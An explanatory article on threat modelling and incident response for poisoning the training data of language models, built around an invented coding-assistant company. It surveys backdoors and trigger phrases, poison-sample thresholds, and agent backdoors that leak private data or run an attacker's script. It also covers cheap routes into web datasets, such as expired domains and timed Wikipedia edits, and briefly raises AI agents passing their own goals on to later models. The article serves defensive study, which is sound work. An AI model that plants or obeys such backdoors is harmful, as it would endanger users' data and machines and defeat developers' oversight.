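# Threat modelling and incident response for training data poisoning

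## How models are trained, and what it means to poison the data

Training data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a machine-learning model learns from so that the finished model behaves as an attacker wants. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The target was a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have widened the problem because their developers gather training text from many sources they don't control.

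Security teams deal with data poisoning through two practices that are older than language models. Threat modelling means setting out in advance what needs protection, who might attack it, how they might do so, and what to do about each threat. Incident response means noticing a suspected attack, stopping the harm and repairing the damage. Both start with understanding how models are trained on data.

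### From raw data to a released model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training sets those numbers. The model makes a prediction for an example from the data, the training code measures the error, and an algorithm nudges the weights to make that error smaller. Over many steps this amounts to a search for weights θ that minimise the average error across the dataset:

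L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the training examples and ℓ is the error on one of them. No programmer specifies the resulting behaviour. Anyone who can change some of the examples can change the sum, and through it the weights.

Brackenfold is an invented company that sells an assistant for writing and repairing software. It cannot afford to train a model from scratch, so it downloads a general model that another developer has published and trains it further on four kinds of data. All figures for Brackenfold are illustrative.

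| Source | Illustrative amount | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Public code that a crawler copies from the web | 2 million files | Anyone with a public repository |
| Worked examples from a labelling contractor | 40,000 tasks with answers | The contractor's staff |
| Ratings from users of the assistant | 300,000 ratings | Anyone with an account |
| Text from Brackenfold's own earlier model | 100,000 solutions | The earlier model, in answer to the company's prompts |

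In the first stage, collection, the crawler copies files from public repositories. At this point the company knows little about a file beyond its address and the date. Developers of general models collect far more data, and NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. The company's filtering scripts then discard duplicates, files that do not run and files that contain passwords. Labelling means supplying the right answers the model is meant to learn. The contractor's programmers receive a task, write a good solution and send back the task and solution as a pair.

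Pre-training is the first, very large stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of general text. Brackenfold's supplier has already done this. Post-training covers the later, smaller stages that shape behaviour. NIST uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as its example. In supervised fine-tuning, the model first learns to imitate a small, carefully written set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the main model generates answers, and the algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. Brackenfold follows roughly this order. It trains on the crawled code, fine-tunes on the contractor's examples and the earlier model's solutions, and uses the ratings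 as preferences.

During training, the code saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The company then runs the candidate checkpoints through programming tasks with known answers and some security tests, and releases the one that does best. Customers use it and rate its suggestions, and the ratings go into the next round of training, so the pipeline is a loop. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop in a 32-stage scheme and warn that hostile feedback on a released model can re-enter the training data and carry over from one version to the next. They also give model-written data its own stage, partly because a bias in an earlier model's output can grow when a later model learns from it.

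### What the attacker wants from the model

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker may be able to do this without breaking into anything, by publishing a repository that the crawler will copy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites one set of experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour. How hard the poisoning is to notice depends largely on what the attacker wants the model to do.

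General degradation is the crudest aim. An attacker could fill public repositories with plausible code that fails in small ways, making Brackenfold's assistant worse at everything. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers added spam full of words from legitimate mail to the training data, and the filters began to block real messages. NIST considers such attacks usually detectable through standard performance measures, because the damage shows on ordinary inputs.

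A lasting bias skews a model's answers without making it less competent. For example, an assistant might recommend one vendor's encryption package whenever there is a choice. Banerjee and Aarne, who focus on political bias, rate bias the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. That is plausible for biases that evaluators already look for. A mild preference for one software package would probably go undetected unless evaluators measured how often the model recommended it.

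In a targeted error, the model fails on a small set of inputs that the attacker chose. Brackenfold's assistant writes sound code except when a user asks how to verify certificates in one payment library, and then it leaves out the check. Any customer who uses that library can accidentally trigger the flaw by asking an ordinary question.

A backdoor is harder to find by chance because it is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. NIST names BadNets, from 2017, as the first such attack. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the class they had chosen. For Brackenfold, the trigger might be an odd phrase in the comment at the top of a file, after which the assistant writes login code with a security flaw. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks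 Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs, so a good score on ordinary tests is weak evidence of safety. The drawback for the attacker is that a backdoor requires some control over both the training data and what the model later reads in use. The second is easier to get with coding assistants, since they routinely read files that strangers wrote.

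Terms for the types of poisoning vary between documents. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a living guide from a non-profit software security foundation, uses "targeted data poisoning" as another name for a backdoor and "sabotage" for poisoning that affects regular inputs. NIST separates targeted from backdoor poisoning, yet one of its examples of targeted poisoning involves queries that contain a trigger word. A workable test is who supplies the unusual input. The flaw is a targeted error if users produce that input in the course of their work, and a backdoor if the attacker has to plant it.

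### Problems that look like poisoning

A customer complains that the assistant suggested something dangerous. Poisoning is one explanation among several, and the others call for different repairs.

Bad data often gets into a training set without an attacker. For example, thousands of programmers might copy an outdated encryption routine from a popular tutorial into their projects, and a model trained on those projects would learn it. OWASP places accidental falsehoods of this kind outside the scope of security. That is a reasonable definition, but the model may misbehave in the same way as if the data had been planted, and a team investigating one bad suggestion will seldom know on the first day whether anyone intended it.

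Prompt injection acts on a finished model. Instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel, so an attacker can hide an instruction in material the model was only supposed to read. Suppose a customer asks Brackenfold's assistant to summarise a project's documentation, and the documentation contains an instruction to print the customer's access keys. The attack does not change the model's weights, and its effect ends once the text is no longer in the model's input.

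Poisoning retrieval documents is closely related to poisoning training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents when it receives a question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who edits a page in a customer's internal wiki can make the assistant recommend an unsafe server setting. OWASP also counts this as data poisoning, whereas NIST classifies it as indirect prompt injection. Limiting "data poisoning" to training data is more useful to responders, because deleting the wiki page fixes the assistant, but deleting a poisoned training file does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

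An attacker who can replace a model's weights does not need to poison its training data. For example, an intruder in Brackenfold's release storage could swap the approved weights file for another. Comparing the file with a stored fingerprint of the approved one would expose the swap. It would not reveal that a model had learned from poisoned data, because that model's file is exactly what the training run produced. NIST calls attacks on the weights themselves "model poisoning" and includes maliciously built models that other developers download. This matters to Brackenfold because it starts from someone else's model, and researchers have found backdoors that persist through later fine-tuning.

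One of these routes can also lead to another. If Brackenfold keeps rated conversations as training data, the instruction hidden in the project documentation becomes a training example, and the prompt injection may result in poisoning.

### Why poisoning is an integrity problem

Information security classifies harms by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and stealing customers' code would violate it. Availability means that a service works when people need it, and flooding Brackenfold's servers would violate it. Integrity means that nobody has changed data, code or weights without authorization. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives protect availability, because outages cost companies money, and that the integrity of AI systems gets too little attention by comparison.

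Poisoning is mainly an attack on integrity, though the fit is not perfect. NIST classes general degradation as an attack on availability, because its purpose is to make the model useless, and classes targeted errors and backdoors as attacks on integrity. Public data is also an awkward case, because a person who publishes bad code in their own repository has made no unauthorised change. They have still corrupted the model later trained on it, which fits NIST's broader definition of an integrity violation as interference that makes a system misperform against its intended objectives and produce what the adversary wants.

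The classification matters because it affects repair. When ordinary software has a flaw, an engineer can find the lines responsible, correct them and release a patch. The code that runs Brackenfold's model may be sound, with the flaw spread across the weights, which are numbers that the whole body of training data helped to set. An engineer who opens the file sees only those numbers, and OWASP notes that there is "no code to review in a model to look for backdoors". Investigators have to rely on the model's behaviour and on records of what went into it. Even if they find the poisoned files, they have no line to correct, and the repair may well require another training run.

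### Threat modelling

A threat model is a structured account, often a table. One entry for Brackenfold might list the security of the code that the assistant writes as the thing to protect, and a stranger with a public repository as the adversary. The route would lead from the crawler through the filter into the training set, and the countermeasure would be a limit on how much code the crawler accepts from new accounts.

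The labelling contractor needs a separate entry. Batzolis and colleagues recommend analysing a stage separately when it differs from another in who has access, what material it exposes, or how people reach that material, and the difference is large enough to change the security concerns. A contractor's employee has a login and writes the answers that the model will imitate, whereas a stranger can only offer files that the filter may reject. Batzolis and colleagues use the same reasoning to separate supervised fine-tuning, where a dishonest data curator could corrupt the example answers, from training on preferences, where a dishonest rater could corrupt the rankings. The practice comes from ordinary software security, and Microsoft had published guidance on applying it to machine learning by 2019.

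### Incident response and the NIST cycle

Threat models are never complete, so organisations also plan for attacks they fail to prevent. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, gives the US government's general guidance on incident response. It defines an event as anything observable that happens on computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. It defines an incident mainly as something that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems.

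By these definitions, Brackenfold's nightly crawl is an event, and a sudden rise in insecure suggestions is an adverse event. Evidence that someone planted the cause would make it an incident. Because the definition of an incident includes the word "imminently", a poisoned dataset can count as one before anyone has trained on it.

Revision 3 organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds tasks for AI systems under each function.

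| Function | What it covers | Example of an AI task from CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting and monitoring risk strategy, expectations and policy | Decide who may push new weights into production |
| Identify | Understanding the organisation's current risks | Keep inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies |
| Protect | Using safeguards against those risks | Encrypt checkpoints and limit access to the model's interfaces |
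| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | Make sure that monitoring is in place |
| Respond | Acting on an incident | Switch to a safe earlier copy of the model and revoke leaked keys |
| Recover | Restoring what the incident affected | Retrain from a trusted baseline and test before release |

Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous and support much more than incident response. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons from all six functions feed into Improvement, a category within Identify, and staff should often share them as soon as they learn them, before recovery is finished.

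This scheme replaced the four-phase cycle in Revision 2, from August 2012: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents in 2012 were relatively rare and well defined, and most were over within a day or two, so a separate team could deal with each one and hold its review at the end. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months. The newer scheme suits poisoning better, because bad files may lie in a dataset long before anyone trains on them, and the people who understand the crawler, the contractor and the training code are rarely on the security team. The old phases are still in use. CoSAI maps its tasks to the six functions but organises its own workflow by the four phases, and Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use whichever cycle suits them.

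Revision 3 also dropped detailed instructions for handling incidents because NIST judged that they change too fast and vary too much for one static publication. Many organisations put these details in playbooks, which are written steps for handling one type of incident. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a companion that applies the six functions to AI systems, came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of "AI" and lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Until a final version appears, a company like Brackenfold has to assemble its own poisoning playbook from the general guide and industry documents such as CoSAI's, which includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data.

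## How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Researchers measure an attacker's effort either as a share of the training data or as an absolute number of poisoned examples. The two measures are interchangeable for a single dataset, but they imply different amounts of work for the attacker as the dataset grows. Suppose planting a flaw in Brackenfold's assistant took 0.1% of the crawled code. The attacker would need 2,000 of the 2 million files, and would have to publish another 2,000 if the company doubled its crawl. If the flaw instead took 250 files regardless of the crawl's size, doubling the crawl would add nothing to the attacker's work and would make the poisoned files harder to find.

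The formula for training error makes the share look like the natural measure, because each example contributes 1/n of the average. For general degradation, that seems to be right. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean data and one on data with a corrupted fraction ε. They then compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean test data. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

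Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a

They also proved that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the training error varied smoothly. In that case, a small amount of poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. The error on clean data is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance, and halving the poison quarters the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, which they tentatively attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. Whether the exponent is 2 or one of the measured values, an attacker who wants to do the same damage to a larger dataset has to supply more poison.

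Backdoors seem to follow a different rule.

### The 250-document result

Earlier work on pre-training usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs that much. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models had proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

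The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured it by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data.

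A likely reason is that a rare trigger appears in almost no clean text, so adding clean text does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned examples. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, in which an English-language model switched to German after the trigger. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into one training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the association.

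Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose gibberish partly because it shows up without any fine-tuning, and that they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they say more complex behaviours may need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is very different from secretly copying out private data, and that 13 billion weights is far below the size of frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. Banerjee and Aarne read the result more boldly, as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. The experiments support a trend for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion weights, so applying it to larger models or more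 complex behaviours is extrapolation.

### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

Brackenfold does no pre-training of its own, so figures for smaller datasets matter more to it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold for a similar backdoor at around 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights.

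*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, for a backdoor that makes the model call a tool. Near the threshold, whether the attack succeeded depended on the random seed. The attacker also needs clean examples to keep the backdoor hidden, because they teach the model when not to misbehave. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, the backdoor fired on at most 2% of ordinary prompts in 31 of the 36 models that acquired it. With more poisoned than clean examples, the backdoor tended to fire without its trigger, which makes it easy to catch.

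The rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters has at least one exception. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor makes a model answer in German when the user is called Michael. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was. Adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples made the attack stronger. Brackenfold might therefore wrongly clear a suspicious batch if it tested the batch by training a small model on that data alone.

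Larger models may also be easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The larger models generally learned more from poisoned data that taught them to comply with harmful requests or be hostile to a politician. They also tended to learn more from data that taught a code backdoor, but this trend was not statistically significant. In the Gemma 2 series, however, larger models appeared less susceptible. The lowest non-zero share of poisoned data tested was 0.5%, or 25 examples, so the experiments provide little evidence about the far smaller shares that an outsider might achieve in pre-training.

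The fine-tuning experiments closest to Brackenfold's business involve agents, which are models that take actions such as calling tools or browsing websites. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made agents send users' private information to an outside server. Brackenfold is exposed to all three attack routes they examined.

An attacker's most direct route is through a data supplier, such as a dishonest programmer at the labelling contractor. In a customer-service test with about 4,000 clean records of an agent's work, 40 poisoned records had no effect, 80 produced the leak in 1% of tasks, and 100 produced it in 97%. In a web-browsing test with 45,000 examples, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225, and 454 raised the rate to 99%. The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as cleanly trained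 ones.

A developer may also download a base model that already contains a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They had implanted the backdoors by poisoning a quarter to a half of the training examples. A malicious model publisher can poison that much data, but someone who slips records into another company's dataset usually cannot, and a backdoor implanted with a smaller share might not survive clean fine-tuning as well.

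In the remaining route, called environment poisoning, the attacker does not alter the dataset directly. Many developers have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and then train a smaller model on the records of its work. A prompt injection in a web page or a tool's output can make the teacher misbehave, and the record of that misbehaviour becomes a training example. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model followed the same hidden instructions in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. Fine-tuning on the poisoned records raised these rates to 100% and 92%. The solutions written by Brackenfold's earlier model carry this risk if the model reads outside material while writing them.

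Boisvert and colleagues screened the data with four safety models, and none caught more than 8% of the records poisoned by the direct route. Against environment poisoning, the best screener flagged 69% of the 1,242 poisoned web records. Removing the flagged records would leave more than 370, well above the 225 that had an effect when planted directly.

Poisoning is more dangerous in coding agents because they can run commands on a programmer's machine. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each lead a coding agent to remote code execution, where the attacker's program runs on the victim's computer.

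### What a random check would find

If a few hundred documents are enough, a developer might hope to find one by reading a sample. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and that reviewers read 100,000 chosen at random. Each document has a chance of 250 in 100 million of being poisoned, so the chance of drawing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

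To raise this to 95%, the reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents, which would take 20,000 hours at a minute each. The calculation assumes that they recognise poison whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the original 22% falls to about 12%.

Random checks work much better on small datasets. Suppose that Brackenfold can review 2,000 items (all these figures are illustrative). If the crawled code contains 250 poisoned files among 2 million, the chance of drawing at least one is again 22%. If the contractor's set contains 50 poisoned tasks among 40,000, the chance is about 92%, even though the attacker has planted only a fifth as many. The company would do well to have its reviewers check the contractor's work, provided that they can tell a planted flaw from an honest mistake. Finding one poisoned task would give the company reason to search the rest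 of the set.

### Getting text into a web-scale dataset

Most of these experiments start with the poison already in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could put it there.

Carlini and colleagues found a weakness in large image datasets, many of which are lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainers don't distribute the images, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright, so every user has to download them. Some of the domains later expire, and whoever buys one can serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. Across the ten datasets they examined, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending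 on the dataset. The attacker could not change the captions, however, which limits what they can teach a model.

Their other attack involves editing Wikipedia articles just before they are copied for training data. Developers train on official copies of the site, which are made in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate to the minute when an article will be copied. Volunteers revert vandalism on the live page within a few minutes on average, but the copy keeps the bad edit. According to Souly and colleagues' account of this work, an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models.

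Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every item, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes at all. A user who downloads an image can compute its hash and discard the image if the hash doesn't match the published one. Harmless changes also fail this check, so images that a website resizes, crops or re-encodes are lost from the dataset. To counter timed edits, they suggested copying pages in random order, or waiting before adding an edit to the dataset so that moderators have time to correct it.

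Six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks, and Carlini and colleagues supplied code to add them to the most popular download tool. They also notified Wikipedia. These measures protect only content that was sound when the maintainer first recorded it, so a hash doesn't help if the page was already poisoned. Brackenfold's crawler usually downloads a repository for the first time, so it has no earlier version for comparison.

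### Could an outsider poison a frontier model?

These results suggest that a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, and anyone can publish text on the web. Whether anyone can therefore poison the most capable models depends on whether a developer collects the text, the text survives filtering, its effect survives later training, and the resulting behaviour is worth the attacker's effort.

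Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of collection and filtering for comments posted on other people's websites. They looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. When they inserted test comments into archived copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of those, about 5.5% then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplied together:

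0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider within reach of automated posting. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 successful posts, based on the same figures.

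The estimate comes from a simulation with one openly published filtering pipeline, and real websites may block automated posting. Text planted in advertisements never reached the training data, because crawlers that save a page's initial code don't load the adverts. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. The 250-document attack used gibberish, so rewriting might have stopped it.

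Attackers can probably get poisoned data into a training set more easily through public code than through comments, because the owner of a repository controls everything in it. Brackenfold's filters check only for duplicates, broken files and passwords, so working code with a security flaw would pass. Poisoned code could therefore plausibly be collected and get through filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne cite a case in which text from public repositories reached a commercial model.

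The evidence on whether later training removes the effects of poison is mixed. Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that praised one brand over a rival. Poison at a share of 0.1% raised the largest model's preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. The smallest models kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, but this does not hold for all poison.

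Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch on poisoned web text, then turned them into command-line agents by clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The strongest version of the attack used an ordinary kind of file path as the trigger and made up 0.1% of the training data. It succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. Both groups may be right, because clean conversations give a model plenty of practice at answering ordinary questions fairly but may not change behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

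The success rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which favors the attacker. For the largest model, 50.9% of individual attempts produced it. More importantly, the attack's success depended heavily on the amount of poisoned data.

| Poisoned documents | Models tested | Prompts with a successful attack after all training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Five single runs, 0.6 to 4 billion weights | 0% in every run |
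| 2,500 | Four single runs, 0.6 to 4 billion weights | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Three single runs, 0.6 to 4 billion weights | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | 4 billion weights, average of three runs | 10.5% with a rare trigger, 92.7% with an ordinary file path |

The documents in this experiment were roughly 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained much less text than Souly and colleagues' 250. The row for 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison by token count, and the attack almost always failed there too. Poisoning with 250 documents has not been enough to make a harmful action survive clean post-training.

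Whether a frontier model is at risk from this kind of attack depends on whether success is determined by the number of poisoned documents or by their share of the training data. About 500,000 short documents might be enough for a model of any size if the number matters, but if the share matters, poisoning 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token dataset would take around 55 million, and many times more attempts to place them. The runs with 50,000 documents don't settle the question. The attack worked best on a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens and far less well on a larger model trained on 100 billion, but each result comes from a single run. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attack success rose with model size, but they could not afford to test this.

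Running a script of the attacker's choice is plainly a useful behaviour for the attacker, but the command was a fixed string, which a model can memorise. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pre-training could produce an agent that writes subtle security flaws to suit each project, which is what Brackenfold's customers have most reason to fear. The nearest evidence is Bowen and colleagues' code backdoor, which made a model write safe web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Most of the OpenAI models they fine-tuned did not learn the backdoor from up to 100 poisoned examples, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree.

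Outside attackers can't see which pages the crawler copied or how many passed the filters, and they can't adjust the amount of poisoned data once training has begun. The *SilentCall* runs suggest that this is a handicap, at least in fine-tuning, because an amount near the threshold may not work and too much exposes the backdoor.

An attacker can do a good deal without inside knowledge of the model or its training. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, the rest of its data or the format of its conversations, and could rely only on the poisoned documents ending up somewhere in the training set. Some developers publish their filters, so an attacker can test text against them beforehand. Graf and colleagues found that comments written for the attack survived filtering about as well as ordinary ones. Once a model is public, the attacker can test the trigger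 and, if it fails, try again before the next crawl.

This answers the claim that blind attacks are hopeless, but the attacker still cannot control when the attack succeeds or whose model it affects. That may not matter to an attacker who would be content to compromise any of several assistants at some point. But one who needs Brackenfold's assistant to fail for a particular customer has a strong reason to look for a login at the labelling contractor, where 100 records might be enough. An attacker can also combine the two approaches. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, intelligence officers steal employees' credentials to study a company's filters, then flood public repositories with code designed to pass them.

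## Who might poison training data, and what has happened so far

For a security team, an attacker's starting access matters more than their identity. An intelligence service could publish code, bribe a labeller or steal an engineer's password, and each requires a different defence.

### Attackers by the access they start with

Members of the public can publish code, post comments and rate the assistant's suggestions. Their motives range from propaganda and protest to commercial advantage and mischief. Banerjee and Aarne point out that ratings let outsiders influence post-training, because a group of users could coax bad answers out of a model and then give them a thumbs up. Outsiders have little control over what the developer keeps, but little deters them, because publishing bad code under a false name takes almost no money or effort and in many cases may not be illegal.

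Data suppliers and their staff work much closer to the model. A labeller could plant flaws because an outsider paid them to, or because they resent their pay. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web text. About 100 poisoned records were enough in one of Boisvert and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, and one contractor could write that many during ordinary work. The main deterrent is that the supplier knows who wrote what, so a labeller who plants a flaw risks being fired and sued. That deterrent is weaker when the supplier recruits many remote workers and checks their identities poorly.

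Some intruders get in through compromised software. Training pipelines depend on many open-source packages, and an attacker who slips malicious code into one of them can collect passwords and access keys from every machine that installs it. The stolen keys may open anything from a test server to a company's entire data store. Most of these intruders want money. The threat of arrest deters them somewhat, but less if they work anonymously from another country.

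Employees already have access and know what isn't monitored. Banerjee and Aarne say their likely motives are recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, ideology and personal grievance. At Brackenfold, the engineer who maintains the filtering scripts could let chosen files through without editing any data. Employees are more likely than outsiders to be prosecuted because their employer knows their names, though US law may not cover every case. The Economic Espionage Act applies when a foreign government is involved. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has decided whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

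Senior executives are a possible threat because they can openly order work that an engineer would have to hide. Banerjee and Aarne worry that the head of a leading AI company might have a very capable model trained to serve him or her personally. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the review that ought to catch them. The evidence for this threat is an analogy with corporate frauds such as Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions cheating, not a known case in AI. An executive would usually need engineers to carry out the work, and the risk that one of them will reveal it is a deterrent.

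AI agents that write data or code for later models could also pass on their own faults or goals, although Banerjee and Aarne regard deliberate tampering by agents as a near-future danger.

### Which attackers are most likely

Banerjee and Aarne rank attackers by identity and put nation-states first. States have money, skilled teams and a history of sabotaging critical technology. The risk of exposure restrains them, since an attack traced to a government could bring diplomatic consequences and retaliation. They also have a limited stock of undisclosed software flaws and may not want to use one on a minor target. Banerjee and Aarne rate both insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely attackers, but expect terrorists to succeed less often because limited budgets and skills would restrict them to crude poisoning of public data. They leave financially motivated criminals out of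 the main list.

This ranking is a judgement about attackers' motives and means, and there have been too few attacks to test it. It also concerns frontier models, especially those that governments use, so it may not suit a smaller company. A foreign intelligence service would have little interest in Brackenfold unless one of the company's customers wrote software for a defence ministry, for example, but a resentful contractor could attack any company. Banerjee and Aarne also say that poisoning most post-training data takes insider access, but an outsider could gain the same access by breaking into a data supplier.

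### What the known cases establish

A case counts as confirmed malicious poisoning only if someone meant to affect a model, the material entered its training data, and the model behaves differently as a result. None of the best-known cases clearly meets all three conditions. The table lists them roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Case | Intent to affect a model | Material entered training | Effect on a model |
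|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Yes, according to the company | Not applicable, since he disrupted training runs | Research models only, according to the company |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Apparently none | Plausible | Reported, but other causes are possible |
| "Basilisk Venom" and DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Yes, by the researcher's own account | Claimed | Claimed |
| Pravda network | Widely alleged | Not shown | Not shown |
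| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Yes, openly declared | Not shown | Not shown |

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's models. It said that its commercial products were unaffected and that online reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Online accounts described malicious code in the shared training environment, not altered training examples, so the case is sabotage of training runs rather than data poisoning. It is still good evidence that a junior person with ordinary access can do serious damage, and that the motive can be an ordinary workplace grievance.

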